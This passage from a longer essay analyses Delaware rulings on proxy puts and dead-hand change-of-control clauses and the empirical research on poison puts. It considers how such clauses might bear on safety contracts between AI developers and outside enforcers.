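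Under a safety contract, the closest equivalent to a looter would be a candidate who planned to break the contract, perhaps by releasing a model without the required tests. A board could probably refuse to approve that person. A general impression that the challengers cared less about safety would probably not be enough to justify a refusal, because it is too similar to an ordinary belief that the current directors are better.

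Candidates who promised to honour every term of the contract but cut every safety measure it didn't mention would be a harder case. Under Strine's reasoning, the board would probably have to approve them, because the enforcer would still receive everything the developer had promised.

### A ban on campaigning

Strine ruled on March 8, the day after the hearing, when TPG had about a week left to collect consents. Until the board approved TPG's candidates for the purposes of the notes, he barred it from asking shareholders to withdraw their consents, relying on withdrawals it had already obtained, or obstructing TPG's campaign in any way. He did not order the board to approve the candidates, and once it did, it would be free to campaign against them.

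Courts are reluctant to order a board to make a particular business decision, especially before a trial. The ban left SandRidge's directors free to refuse approval, but if they did, they would have had to stay silent for the rest of the contest. Law professor Larry Hamermesh called the ban a "nuanced alternative" to such an order and said it was no less effective. BLB&G credits the ruling with opening the way for new directors to take control of the board.

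This was a preliminary injunction, so Strine decided only that the directors had probably breached their duties. He also left the noteholders' contract unchanged. That should reassure someone who holds a safety right, because it means a court can correct a board's behaviour without cancelling the right. The court could do so here because the board had the power to approve the incoming directors, which the clause in the later Healthways case did not give.

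### Hills Stores and its executives

SandRidge's directors relied on *Hills Stores Company v. Bozic*, in which a board had refused approval and won. Strine had also decided that case, in February 2000. His opinion, available on FindLaw, concerned a chain of 152 discount department stores that had left bankruptcy in 1993.

Less than a year later, Dickstein Partners, an investment fund with about 12% of the shares, pressed Hills to borrow money and buy back $150 million of its stock. The board feared managers would leave during the fight, so it promised seven executives three times their annual pay if they resigned after a change of control that the board hadn't approved. The board could waive this condition for a buyer it liked, which also gave it some bargaining power. Shareholders sued over the agreements, and in the settlement Dickstein gave up its right to challenge them.

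Dickstein returned in 1995, offering to buy the whole company and nominating its own slate of directors. The first version of the offer would have cost $642 million, of which only $75 million was equity, and Dickstein could commit only half of that equity. The board considered the plan harmful but let shareholders decide. Just before the vote, Dickstein asked the board to approve the change of control solely for the purposes of the employment agreements, which would have saved about $20 million, but the board refused.

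Dickstein's slate won. The executives resigned and collected their payments, and the company's main bank called in its loan. The new board then sued the old directors over the payments. Dickstein never bought Hills, and another chain acquired it in 1999 for $1.50 a share.

The old directors won under the Unocal test. They had concluded that Dickstein's control would harm Hills, and the other side offered no evidence that they were wrong. The executives had stayed through two takeover fights because of the promise, so approving the change merely to avoid paying them would have been bad faith. Strine did not think a responsible board could treat its promise as "essentially phony". But he ordered the executives being sued to return the amount they had been paid above what the agreements allowed.

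### Lenders, employees and safety enforcers

In *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy, Inc.*, Strine explained that *Hills* didn't help SandRidge's board, partly because the facts differed. Hills was financially fragile, and its directors could point to a challenger with shaky financing and a plan to load the company with debt. SandRidge's directors had identified nothing comparable.

Strine also argued that the two contracts protected different interests. Lenders want repayment, which financial covenants can protect, and their notes change hands like any other security. An employee wants to be paid too, but she also "has an obvious interest in knowing who her boss is", and no financial covenant can protect her from a manager with a completely different approach. He warned against treating every change-of-control clause alike, because the other party's legitimate expectations should influence how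 the board uses its discretion.

The holder of a safety right could argue that it is more like the employee. It cares how the company will behave, which a stronger balance sheet doesn't address. If an enforcer had spent years evaluating a developer's models in return for such a promise, the board could say that approving directors who planned to abandon the tests would be bad faith, as it would have been at Hills.

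But the comparison could also hurt the enforcer. A party that cares about who runs the company can object to new directors on many more grounds than a lender can. Directors who wanted to keep their seats could use those objections against almost any challenger, so a judge might be more suspicious of the clause.

Like a lender, the enforcer can also protect itself with specific covenants. An employee can't list in advance every decision that would make a new boss intolerable, but a safety contract can list the tests a model must pass before release. If those tests are compulsory whoever sits on the board, the enforcer has much less need for a say in who the directors are. The likeness to a lender seems to me the stronger side of the comparison.

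Hills is also a weaker precedent than it first appears. Dickstein had agreed not to challenge the employment agreements, so the court had to accept that the original board had a proper purpose and that Hills got fair value for its promise. An AI developer's shareholders would have made no such concession, and they would probably begin by asking why the board signed the contract.

A footnote in the Hills opinion describes a case closer to a safety clause. The pension plans in *Sutton Holding v. DeSoto* (1991) barred the company from ending them or cutting benefits for five years after a change in control that its board hadn't approved. Like a safety clause, this restricted how a new owner could run part of the business instead of requiring a payment. Chancellor Allen, who heard the case, said the term seemed to call for the Blasius test. He thought the term was meant to stop a buyer from using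 surplus pension money to fund a takeover, not to give the pensioners a useful right. His remark was non-binding, like Lamb's warning in Amylin, but it shows how a judge might read a safety clause with the same structure.

A term that froze a developer's safety policy for five years, but only after a takeover its board opposed, would invite the same suspicion. Shareholders could ask why, if the policy protects the public, the current board or a friendly buyer could drop it. The developer would have a better answer if it accepted the main duties at signing and applied any extra ones to friendly and hostile buyers alike. The main duties would already bind a newly elected board, so the contract might need a board-change trigger only for a modest requirement, such as telling the enforcer within a week who the new directors are.

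## When the company's own board cannot switch the trigger off: Healthways

SandRidge's directors could switch off the trigger in the company's debt contract by approving the challengers, and the court pushed them to do it. A dead-hand proxy put denies the board that option. Healthways, a Tennessee company that ran health programmes for employers and insurers, agreed to one in June 2012. Two years later a shareholder sued over it, although nobody was then trying to replace most of the board.

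### Three seats one year, three the next

Healthways' loan agreement made a change of control a default. The company's lawyer went through the definition at the hearing in *Pontiac General Employees Retirement System v. Ballantine* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2014), and it was much like the one in Amylin's bank loan. A change of control occurred if continuing directors lost their majority on the board over any 24-month period. Continuing directors were those in office on the first day of the period and any newcomers the board approved, but the board could not approve a newcomer who first joined because of "an actual or threatened solicitation of proxies" by anyone other than the board.

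Suppose a company with 11 directors has a $400 million loan on these terms, and challengers win three seats in June 2027. They could seek three more in 2028 or wait until 2029.

| Annual meeting | Seats challengers win | Directors who count towards the trigger | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 7, 2027 | Three | 3 of 11 | No default |
| June 5, 2028 | Three more | 6 of 11 | Default |
| June 11, 2029, if they skip 2028 | Three more | 3 of 11 | No default |

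If they win in 2028, only five continuing directors remain, and the loan goes into default that day. The lenders then decide by majority whether to demand repayment.

If the challengers wait until 2029, the first three will have been on the board for more than 24 months and will count as continuing directors. But if the company held the 2029 meeting a few days earlier, on June 4, those three would still count towards the trigger and the loan would go into default. A board that moved the meeting for that reason would risk a lawsuit like *Schnell*.

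The old directors can't prevent the 2028 default by approving the new ones, even unanimously. A settlement with the challengers doesn't help either. In 2014 Healthways agreed to nominate three candidates from North Tide Capital, an investment firm that owned 11% of its shares. The three candidates still counted towards the trigger because the agreement had ended a threatened contest. A company in this position can only ask its lenders for a waiver or borrow elsewhere to repay them.

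SunTrust, the agent bank for Healthways' lenders, said the clause protected the lenders from a sudden wholesale change in the board. But it covered only some such changes. Six of the 11 directors could have resigned and let the others replace them with strangers, and the lenders would have had no right to object. A safety clause that counted every new director would also have a dead hand, because no board vote could switch it off, but it would treat directors chosen by the board the same as those chosen by challengers.

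### Poison pills that a new board couldn't cancel

Delaware courts had already dealt with dead-hand provisions in poison pills. *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc.*, decided by the Court of Chancery in July 1998, involved a luxury home builder whose pill attached one right to each share. If anyone acquired 15% of the company without the board's consent, every other shareholder could use each right to buy two new shares at half price. If they all did so, a bidder with 15 of every 100 shares would end up with 15 of 270, or less than 6%. Few bidders would knowingly accept that, so the pill works mainly as a threat.

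A board can normally cancel its poison pill, so a hostile bidder can get around the pill by winning a proxy contest and having its new directors cancel it. When the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a pill in *Moran v. Household* (1985), it relied partly on shareholders' power to vote the board out.

Until 2007, only directors who had been in office when Toll Brothers' board adopted its poison pill, or successors they had approved, could cancel it. If shareholders replaced the whole board, nobody would have the power to cancel the pill.

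Vice Chancellor Jacobs refused to dismiss a shareholder's lawsuit against Toll Brothers. He read Delaware's corporation statute as requiring a company to put any limit on its board's authority, and any difference between directors' voting powers, in its certificate of incorporation. The shareholder alleged that Toll Brothers' certificate contained no such terms. Jacobs also held that the directors might have breached their duty of loyalty, because shareholders who wanted a board that could accept a takeover would have to vote for the sitting directors, even if they disliked them. He thought this arrangement could fail both the Unocal and the Blasius tests.

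Quickturn, which made equipment for checking chip designs, tried a milder version the next month. Mentor Graphics, a rival, had offered $12.125 a share and planned to replace the board. Quickturn's directors replaced the dead hand in their pill with a six-month ban on any newly elected majority cancelling it, if doing so would help a bidder that had backed the majority's election. They also delayed the shareholder meeting by about three months, so Mentor would have had to wait at least nine months.

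The Court of Chancery held a trial and found the six-month bar an unreasonable response to the bid. In *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, decided on December 31, 1998, the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the bar was invalid, but for a simpler reason. The statute gives a new board full power to manage the company. The old board had taken away part of that power in "an area of fundamental importance to the shareholders", the sale of the company, and the bar was invalid even though it was temporary.

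### From a pill to a loan

*Dead Hand and No Hand Pills*, a paper that discusses *Quickturn*, treats both poison pills and the change-of-control clauses in bonds as ways for a company to commit itself in advance to a course it might later want to abandon. The comparison is useful, but a board adopts a pill on its own, whereas a lender provides money in exchange for the clause.

A new board that faces a proxy put also keeps all its legal powers. It can sell the company, change its strategy or repay the loan, though it may struggle to afford the repayment. The argument from the statute is therefore much weaker against a loan than against a pill. Almost any long contract makes some of a future board's choices expensive, and if that were enough to invalidate a contract, companies couldn't sign 20-year leases.

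The argument about shareholders' votes carries over better. Jacobs quoted Chancellor Allen's main objection to the pension terms in *Sutton Holding v. DeSoto*, that the "enemy" included anyone shareholders elected without the board's nomination. The same was largely true at Healthways. Shareholders who have to vote for the sitting directors to avoid a default are under much the same pressure as those who have to vote for them to keep a takeover possible.

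*Quickturn* may matter more for a safety contract than for a loan. The court repeated an earlier holding that a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it makes directors act against their duties. A promise to test each model before release is probably enforceable, because it commits the company to a task, as a supply contract does. But a contract that bars any new board from approving a sale for six months is much closer to what Quickturn's directors did, even if its purpose is safety.

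### Eight days after a shareholder vote

Healthways' shareholders elected only part of the board each year, so a challenger needed two elections to win a majority. In 2012 New York State's pension fund proposed electing all the directors every year. On May 31 shareholders backed the proposal by about 10 to 1, against the board's wishes. The vote was advisory, but the board gave in the following year.

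On June 8, eight days after the vote, Healthways signed a new loan agreement that provided a $200 million term loan and let the company borrow up to $200 million more as needed. The previous agreement, from 2010, had contained an ordinary proxy put, which the board could switch off. The new one added the dead hand. Lawyers for the shareholder that later sued pointed out that it took two elections to replace most of the board under the system the company was giving up, and would take three to do so safely under the new one.

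In 2013 Healthways borrowed another $145 million on terms that meant a default on either this loan or the earlier one could trigger a default on the other. That December North Tide publicly called on the board to remove the chief executive. It then nominated four candidates for the board, and the two sides settled for three seats in June 2014.

The shareholder that sued, a pension fund for Pontiac city employees, had asked Healthways in March 2014 for its records on the clause. According to the fund, Healthways produced nothing to show that its directors had discussed the dead hand, bargained over it or got anything for it. That June the fund sued the directors and SunTrust, asking the court to declare that the directors had breached their duties and that the clause was unenforceable.

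### A gun on the hill

The directors asked Vice Chancellor Laster to dismiss the case as unripe, meaning it was too early for a court to decide. They listed what would have to happen before the lenders could demand their money. Shareholders would have to re-elect North Tide's three directors, and somebody else would have to propose at least three more candidates. The board would have to reject those candidates, who would then have to win a contested election. Finally, the lenders would have to refuse a waiver and choose to declare a default.

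Laster compared the clause to artillery on a hill above a town. People in the town change their behaviour as soon as they see the gun, before anyone fires it. Similarly, a shareholder who wanted four new directors might nominate only two, or might not run a contest at all. "A truly effective deterrent is never triggered," he said in his October 2014 ruling. If shareholders had to wait until lenders used the clause, they could never challenge one that worked perfectly as a deterrent.

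Waiting could also have made it too late to sue. Laster noted that a claim against directors for signing a contract generally arises when they sign it, so the time limit might run out while the courts were still calling the case premature. The people with the most at stake often can't or won't sue. The fund's lawyers said that a challenger doesn't want to tell voters during a campaign that the clause could sink it. They later added that investors who bought shares after the signing might have no right to challenge the contract.

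Laster followed *Toll Brothers*, where there was also no proxy contest under way, and said he saw no relevant difference between the two cases on ripeness. Another present harm he identified was that three Healthways directors already had a lesser status than their colleagues, because the loan agreement did not count them as continuing directors.

A deterrent effect can be harder to show. *Recent Chancery Court Opinions on Ripeness* (Zeberkiewicz and Norman, 2014) contrasts Healthways with a lawsuit against the drug company Allergan that the same court found unripe less than a month later. Allergan's shareholders could remove directors at a special meeting but couldn't always elect replacements there. The court doubted that this limit deterred anyone, since investors were already campaigning to remove six of the nine directors. North Tide's contest at Healthways isn't similar evidence against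 deterrence, because its four candidates were too few to trigger the clause.

Zeberkiewicz and Norman also found it unclear whether Laster had ruled that the claim about the clause's enforceability was ripe. But Laster clearly allowed the claim that the directors had breached their duties by agreeing to the clause.

An AI developer's shareholders could use the same reasoning to challenge a dead-hand safety clause as soon as they learned of it. The enforcer would not welcome a lawsuit, but would be better off facing it before the developer was sold. If a court struck the clause down then, the developer could still agree to a replacement, whereas after a sale the enforcer would have to ask the new owner for one.

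### How a lender became a defendant

The fund accused SunTrust of aiding and abetting the directors' breach. Such a claim requires showing that someone else breached a duty of loyalty or care, that the defendant knowingly participated in the breach, and that harm resulted. SunTrust's lawyer said he could find no earlier case in which anyone had brought this claim against a lender over such a clause. He argued that the bank had simply negotiated good terms for itself, and that the fund had not alleged that anyone at the bank had even spoken to Healthways' directors.

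Laster agreed that a lender may bargain as hard as it likes. It could demand a 20% rate, because that only sets the lender's interests against the borrower's. A dead-hand put also sets the directors' interests against their company's, because it makes them harder to replace. This gives them a personal reason to accept it when they should perhaps be resisting it or asking for a lower rate in return. Laster held that a lender that takes advantage of such a conflict loses the protection the law normally gives to hard bargaining. That doesn't make the lender liable, but a court may look into what it knew.

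SunTrust also argued that the clause was standard in the market and that lenders like to know who their borrowers are. To the first argument, Laster replied that "at the time of a riot, rioting is market." On the second, he asked why financial covenants wouldn't protect lenders better. He could see why a lender might want to know who owned a private company, but public companies hold elections every year and often change chief executives. SunTrust's lawyer conceded that lenders seldom used the clause.

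The judge let the claim against SunTrust proceed. The lenders had added the dead hand to an older agreement while shareholders were putting pressure on the board. He also said the change came well after Amylin and SandRidge, in which the court had warned that such clauses were suspect, but SandRidge was decided nine months after Healthways signed. Only the warning in Amylin came first, and SunTrust could have argued that it was about bonds.

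This kind of claim has since become harder to win. In *Columbia Pipeline* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court overturned a judgment against a buyer accused of helping the acquired company's managers breach their duties. The court required proof that the buyer actually knew about the breach and knew that its own part in it was wrong. Warnings in earlier cases may help show what a lender knew, but a plaintiff would probably now need more evidence to win at trial.

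A nonprofit that enforces a safety contract could face the same accusation, and even a weak lawsuit could use up much of its budget. The nonprofit can reduce this risk by bargaining only over matters that don't affect the directors' jobs, such as the tests, the evaluator and the release dates. If the developer's managers offer to add a penalty for electing a new board, the nonprofit should probably refuse, even though the penalty would seem to give it more leverage.

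### The settlement, and what the judge had not decided

Healthways and its lenders agreed in February 2015 to remove the dead-hand provision from the loan agreement. They did so on April 21, and the lenders charged nothing for the change. Under the deal, the company also had to tell its directors, for at least three years, about any term in a contract worth $20 million or more that could affect shareholders' ability to nominate or elect directors. Laster approved the deal on May 8 in the Delaware Court of Chancery case *Pontiac General Employees Retirement System v. Ballantine* (2015).

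Laster also approved $1.2 million for the fund's lawyers, or about $2,000 for each hour they had worked. He was uneasy that nobody could put a dollar value on what they had achieved. He reasoned that if lawyers who settle early deserve 10% to 15% of the benefit, the fee implied a benefit of roughly $8 million to $15 million. Healthways was then worth about $700 million. It had $231 million of long-term debt that the clause might have made due, and $162 million of current assets. He concluded that the fee was, if anything, modest.

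At the same hearing, he corrected misreadings of his 2014 decision, which he called one of his most "misrepresented or misunderstood rulings". He had decided only that the fund could conceivably prove its claims, not that the directors had breached their duties or that SunTrust had helped them do so. He said it was "silly" to read the decision as making every lender liable for every such clause. The decision also did not cover ordinary default terms that had no effect on shareholders' votes.

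In 2014 he had already said that signing a proxy put is not automatically a breach. The outcome would depend on what the directors knew, what they discussed and how they negotiated. By May 2015, as the fund's lawyer acknowledged, no company had defended a dead-hand put at trial.

Laster stressed that Healthways had accepted the clause "in the shadow of a proxy contest", although North Tide's first public letter came 18 months after the company signed. When it signed in June 2012, there had been little more than an embarrassing advisory vote. An AI developer therefore shouldn't assume that a similar clause is safe to sign just because nobody has yet nominated rival directors.

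### More lawsuits, and advice to lenders

Law firms began looking for the same clause at other companies. Davey and Kelly (2015), in *Dead Hand Proxy Puts Face Continued Scrutiny*, counted at least seven lawsuits in the Court of Chancery between the autumn of 2014 and June 2015. Other shareholders first demanded to inspect companies' records, a tactic that McDermott Will & Schulte's *Don’t Be Caught Dead Handed* (2015) also describes.

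Lawyers soon earned less for challenging these clauses. Arris Group, a maker of cable television equipment, removed its dead-hand put shortly after a shareholder sued. In February 2015 Vice Chancellor Glasscock awarded the lawyers $128,000, about a tenth of the later Healthways fee. Arris's clause was weaker because its look-back period restarted every year. Glasscock also thought that removing such clauses was worth less now that courts had called them problematic. He compared removing one to chaining up "a toothless bulldog". Kirkland & Ellis (2015) note that Arris had adopted its clause on a "clear day", with no contest in view, and that the lawyers appealed the award.

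Davey and Kelly, who practised at a Delaware firm, complained that some law firms were suing mainly because companies would rather pay a fee than defend a case. That was probably true of some of the later suits. But the fund's lawyer in the Healthways case reasonably argued that directors and lenders both gain from these clauses, so there may be nobody with a reason to object unless lawyers can earn a fee by challenging them.

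Shapiro (2015) explains in *Recent Developments on “Proxy Puts”* that the ordinary proxy put gives lenders little protection after Amylin and SandRidge, because the old board can switch it off even after losing the contest. Lenders therefore had to choose between a clause the borrower could easily switch off and one that might get them sued.

It is less clear how far lenders changed their standard forms. The fund's lawyer told Laster in 2014 that he believed proxy puts had become less common since Amylin. Davey and Kelly thought the puts might have become more common as shareholders grew more assertive. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, reported that nearly 200 companies had signed new loan agreements with proxy puts since the start of 2014, but that figure isn't limited to the dead-hand kind.

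The advice from law firms was more consistent. Chapman and Cutler (2015) warned lenders to take particular care with public companies that had faced a proxy contest or the threat of one. Shapiro advised lenders to record why the clause protected their loan. She thought boards should generally resist the dead hand unless refusing it would make borrowing harder or more expensive. Davey and Kelly suggested that companies with an existing dead-hand put ask their lenders to remove it, since the lenders might also want to avoid a lawsuit.

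A board can test whether a dead-hand clause is worth having by asking the lender for two quotes, one with the clause and one without. An AI developer could ask for two similar offers from an outside evaluator that wanted a dead-hand trigger in a safety contract. If the evaluator would do the same work on the same terms without the trigger, the directors would struggle to explain to a court what the company had gained by accepting it.

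## What these clauses do to takeovers, share prices and borrowing costs

Companies rarely publish lenders' quotes with and without these clauses, so economists estimate what the clauses are worth by comparing companies that have them with companies that don't. Their best-supported finding is that poison puts protect the bondholders who have them. They also mostly agree that companies with poison puts are less likely to be taken over. They disagree about whether this hurts shareholders and how much lenders will pay for the protection.

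### Protected bonds, and buyouts that didn't happen

Billett and colleagues examined 49 bonds issued by 18 companies that went through leveraged buyouts, nearly all of them after 2000. When the buyouts were announced, the ten bonds with change-of-control covenants gained an average of 2.30% relative to an index of bonds of similar rating and maturity, and the 39 without them lost an average of 6.76%.

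Ten bonds is a small sample, and their gain was not statistically significant, though the difference between the two groups was. Some companies had several bonds in the study. When the researchers averaged each company's bonds first, the overall loss shrank from 4.91% to 1.67% and was no longer significant, so a few companies with many bonds probably account for much of the result. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, since an investor who can sell a bond back at 101 has little to lose from a buyout.

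Billett and colleagues also tested whether the covenants keep buyers away. Among companies that went through leveraged buyouts, 41% had at least one protected bond, compared with 57% of similar companies that nobody bought. In a comparison of 516 companies that adjusted for differences such as size, debt, cash flow and industry, adding a covenant to one bond issue cut the estimated chance of a buyout from 15.8% to 7.8%. Only the relative drop is informative, because buyout targets made up a much larger share of the sample than of the market.

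Ordinary takeovers were also rarer at companies with the covenants. The researchers judged this effect weaker, though it is about as large in some of their estimates. Bondholders often gain from ordinary takeovers, so the covenants seem to have deterred harmless buyers as well as harmful ones.

The main weakness is that companies and lenders chose where to put the covenants. Managers who feared a takeover might have accepted a covenant and also fought off bids in other ways, which would make the covenant's effect look larger than it was. If lenders instead demanded covenants from likely takeover targets, the true effect would be larger than the estimate. Oddly, the amount of protected debt also mattered little once a company had any. If buyers were worried about finding the cash to honour the put, $2 billion of protected bonds should have deterred them more than $200 million.

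These figures allow a rough estimate of what a covenant costs shareholders. Suppose a company has shares worth $1 billion, $400 million of bonds, and a 10% chance of a buyout in the next few years. Shareholders in the buyouts of 1991 to 2006 gained about 24% around the announcement, which would be $240 million here. If the covenant halves the chance of a buyout to 5%, shareholders lose an expected $12 million. If it also lowers the interest rate on the bonds by 0.3 percentage points, the company saves $1.2 million a year and needs ten years to make up the loss. With a reduction of 0.11 points, it needs about 27 years.

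### How much lenders pay for a put

Crabbe studied 72 long-term bonds issued between November 1988 and December 1989, just after the RJR bidding war began. About 40% of them had poison puts, and according to Billett and colleagues, Crabbe found that these bonds paid 24 to 30 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) less than the others.

Fields and colleagues found almost no such saving. They compared 55 bonds with poison puts and ten with another kind of protection against 163 bonds that had neither, all issued between January 1987 and June 1990. Before the RJR takeover, bonds with poison puts paid 37 basis points more than similar unprotected bonds. Those early puts were all weak, and investors may have taken them as a warning that the company expected a takeover. Even bonds issued after the takeover with stronger puts paid only one basis point less than unprotected ones. Both studies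 had only a few dozen bonds with puts, so neither settles the question.

The other kind of protection was a coupon reset, which raises a bond's interest rate if its credit rating falls. The energy company Enron issued notes in 1989 that paid 9.5% but would pay 12% if their rating fell one step below investment grade. The strongest resets applied to any downgrade, so investors didn't have to show that a takeover had caused it. Bonds with resets paid 35 basis points less than unprotected bonds.

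That finding is thin evidence for tying an AI developer's duties to its safety record instead of its ownership. When Fields and colleagues separated the ten reset bonds by credit rating, the saving was statistically significant only for the lowest-rated group, which contained two bonds.

Two early studies of share prices, both from 1994 and summarised by Wang and Xia, also conflict. Cook and Easterwood studied bonds issued in 1988 and 1989 and found that a company's shares tended to fall when it issued poison-put bonds, while its existing bonds rose. Bae, Klein and Padmaraj studied 226 bonds from 1982 to 1990 and found that companies issuing poison-put bonds had better share returns than other issuers.

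Each result fits one of two explanations for why companies agree to these clauses. The efficient-bargain explanation is that shareholders give lenders protection in return for cheaper credit. The entrenchment explanation is that managers accept the clause because it makes them harder to replace, and shareholders bear the cost. Lenders are better protected in both cases, so a rise in the price of existing bonds fits either explanation.

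### Why a ban on one defence can produce another

Arlen and Talley (2003) developed the entrenchment explanation in *Unregulable Defenses and the Perils of Shareholder Choice*, which introduced the term "embedded defenses" for takeover defences in ordinary contracts such as loans and employment agreements. They argued that limits on open defences, such as poison pills, push managers towards these contracts. The contracts are harder for courts to police because they usually have a genuine business purpose and give rights to outsiders. Shareholders may also be worse off than with a poison pill, because the board usually can't cancel a contract on its own when a good offer arrives.

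A policy announced in December 2004 made this theory easier to test. ISS, which advises large investors on how to vote, said it would recommend opposing nearly all the directors of any company that adopted or renewed a poison pill without a shareholder vote. Wang and Xia found that from 2004 to 2010, the share of investment-grade companies with pills fell from 59% to 17%, while the share with poison-put bonds outstanding rose from 7% to 63%.

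These trends could have had separate causes. A new wave of leveraged buyouts also began in 2004, which gave bond investors their own reason to ask for puts. Wang and Xia therefore looked at close shareholder votes on poison pills. A company where 51% of votes went against the pill is probably much like one where 49% did, except that its pill was voted down. If the first company is more likely to issue a poison-put bond the following year, the vote is a plausible reason.

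The study covers 506 votes on poison pills from 2005 to 2021. As the vote against the pill crossed 50%, the chance that the company would issue a poison-put bond in the next year jumped from 0% to 12.5%. The study's other estimates of the jump mostly range from 13 to 26 percentage points.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than the two trends, but only 72 votes fell within ten percentage points of the threshold. An average company in the wider sample had a 21% chance of issuing a poison-put bond in any year, so companies that narrowly lost their pills were still less likely than average to issue one. The jump appears because companies that narrowly kept theirs were unusually unlikely to do so.

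Companies also still use poison pills. Eldar, Kirmse and Wittry (2026), in *The Rise of Anti-Activist Poison Pills*, describe newer pills designed to stop activist investors, with lower ownership triggers and terms that cover investors acting together. A company without a pill can adopt one quickly if a bidder appears. A board that gives up its pill may therefore lose less protection than it seems to, and so have less need of a replacement.

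### Who wanted the put?

Even if losing a pill leads a company to issue poison-put bonds, lenders may have asked for the put, because a company without a pill is easier to take over. Wang and Xia used two tests to find out who wanted it.

They found that bonds were more likely to include poison puts if the company already had other takeover defences, such as a board that shareholders could replace only in stages. Lenders to such a company should have less need of a put, because the company is already harder to take over. The pattern therefore suggests that managers used the puts to protect themselves from takeovers. The link was stronger after 2005 and among investment-grade bonds, where most of the growth in poison puts took place.

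The second test used credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Investors who can buy this insurance should care less about a put, but puts were more common at companies with actively traded swaps. Wang and Xia again conclude that managers wanted the puts. But the link was mainly among riskier companies and was close to zero for investment-grade ones, so it doesn't explain much of the growth after 2005.

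Their figures on borrowing costs are more useful to a drafter. Across 13,498 bonds issued between 1990 and 2021, a poison put was associated with a yield 11 basis points lower, as the efficient-bargain explanation predicts. But if the company had dropped a poison pill in the previous year, its poison-put bonds yielded 33 basis points more than similar bonds without a put. Managers at those companies may have accepted a higher rate to get the put, or lenders may have charged extra because they distrusted the managers.

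Share returns show a similar split. Over the seven trading days around a bond issue, a company's shares returned 0.26 percentage points less if the bond had a poison put, and a further 0.62 points less if the company had also recently dropped a pill. Afterwards, a portfolio of companies that had dropped a pill and issued a poison-put bond within the same year earned 5.1% to 7.3% a year less than expected for its risk. Wang and Xia also report the 7.3% figure in their 2024 version.

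Wang and Xia treat swapping a pill for a put as a sign of entrenched managers, who can destroy value in many ways. They don't claim that the swap caused the whole loss of 7.3% a year, so the figure isn't an estimate of what a poison put costs. The result also concerns an unusual group, since only about 2% of the bonds in their sample came from companies that had dropped a pill in the previous year.

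Wang and Xia's evidence about what those managers did is less convincing. Among companies that had dropped their poison pills, those that then issued poison-put bonds were 64% more likely to announce an acquisition than those that didn't. Wang and Xia interpret this as empire-building by managers protected by a new takeover defence. But the comparison group included companies that issued no bonds, and companies often borrow because they plan to make an acquisition.

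Recent evidence also suggests that takeover defences can help shareholders. *Poison Pills in the Shadow of the Law* (Sepe, Cremers and colleagues, 2025) finds that state laws confirming companies' right to use poison pills raised the value of companies, especially innovative ones with mostly intangible assets, which is a fair description of an AI developer. One possible reason is that managers who don't fear a sudden bid can invest in projects that take years to pay off. The result applies less well to contracts, which are harder to cancel than pills.

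### Dead-hand proxy puts and three court rulings

The evidence on dead-hand proxy puts is more favourable than the Delaware rulings might suggest. Griffith and Reisel's *Dead Hand Proxy Puts and Shareholder Value* (2017) covers 53,132 loans to 7,788 companies between 1994 and 2014. It reports over 2,700 dead-hand puts in loan agreements but fewer than 60 in bond indentures. The share of loans with the clause grew from 0.24% to more than 16%, with a sharp rise after 2008, so Lamb's 2009 warning in *Amylin* evidently didn't stop lenders from using it.

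If dead-hand puts harm shareholders, a ruling that makes them harder to use should raise the share prices of companies that have them. Griffith and Reisel tested this by comparing the share returns of companies with and without dead-hand puts over the three days starting with each of the Amylin, SandRidge and Healthways rulings.

- After Amylin, shares in both groups fell, with no significant difference between them. The ruling came during the financial crisis, so other news may have hidden any effect.
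- After SandRidge, the median return was about -0.4% for companies with the clause and -0.1% for the rest, the opposite of what the entrenchment explanation predicts. The averages for the two groups were almost identical.
- After Healthways, most comparisons showed no significant difference.

Griffith and Reisel conclude that dead-hand puts don't appear to destroy value and may sometimes protect it. Their strongest evidence comes from SandRidge, but that case concerned an ordinary proxy put. Healthways was the only one of the three cases in which the court ruled on a claim about a dead-hand put, and one comparison there favours the entrenchment explanation. The median market-adjusted return was 0.3 percentage points higher for companies with the clause than for those without it, a statistically significant difference. The researchers discount this because the median for companies with the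 clause was not distinguishable from zero. But their test depends on the difference between the groups, and they relied on a difference of the same size after SandRidge.

The effect might also have been too small to detect. Suppose a dead-hand put would cost shareholders 5% of the company's value in a contest for control, and the chance of a contest is 2%. The clause would then lower the share price by 0.1%, which normal price movements over three days could easily hide. Griffith and Reisel similarly suggest that shareholders put little value on their votes until a contest makes them important. That could explain why share prices stayed flat even if the clause does harm when a contest comes.

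Griffith and Reisel's other explanation is that lenders act as gatekeepers. A lender has little reason to block an activist who wants to replace a poor chief executive, but good reason to block one who wants to load the company with debt. Shareholders might benefit in the long run if lenders waived the clause only for the first kind. Amylin's banks did agree to a waiver. But lenders also want more business from the current managers and might refuse a waiver to please them. Griffith and Reisel therefore recommend that courts generally defer to a board's decision to sign the clause but look closely at how the parties use it in a proxy contest.

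### What lenders told SandRidge's judge, and what they charged

In SandRidge, Strine found no reliable evidence that lenders valued protection against a change of board by itself. Griffith and Reisel report that lenders do value it. Loans with a dead-hand put had an average interest margin of 222.86 basis points over the benchmark rate, compared with 231.96 for loans without one. After adjusting for differences between borrowers, they estimate that the clause may save borrowers as much as 50 basis points. On a $400 million loan, the 9.1 basis point difference between the averages is worth $364,000 a year, and a saving of 50 basis points would be worth $2 million a year.

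Their companion paper, *Dead Hand Proxy Puts and Hedge Fund Activism* (2018), also finds that the clause makes loans significantly cheaper. The clause looked better for shareholders when the company had borrowed from the same bank before, and worse when managers were likely to have spare cash to waste. This suggests that the clause has benefits and drawbacks, and the balance depends on the company.

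Strine and the researchers could both be right. He was judging the evidence one board offered about ordinary proxy puts in bonds, while the researchers studied dead-hand puts in loans. A bank could reasonably pay little for a right that the borrower's directors can cancel, and more for one that only the lender can waive.

Some doubt remains about whether the dead hand itself caused the discount. A lender that insists on one may also insist on stricter limits on debt and dividends, which could account for some of the lower rate. The researchers adjusted for many differences between loans and borrowers but couldn't observe what each lender would have charged for the same loan without the clause. An average from thousands of loans also wouldn't prove that a particular board got anything in return for the clause.

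### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the estimates into the yearly cost or saving on $1 billion of debt.

| Study and period | Clause | Interest rate compared with similar debt | Yearly effect on $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crabbe, 1988–89 | Poison put | 24 to 30 basis points lower | Saves $2.4 million to $3 million |
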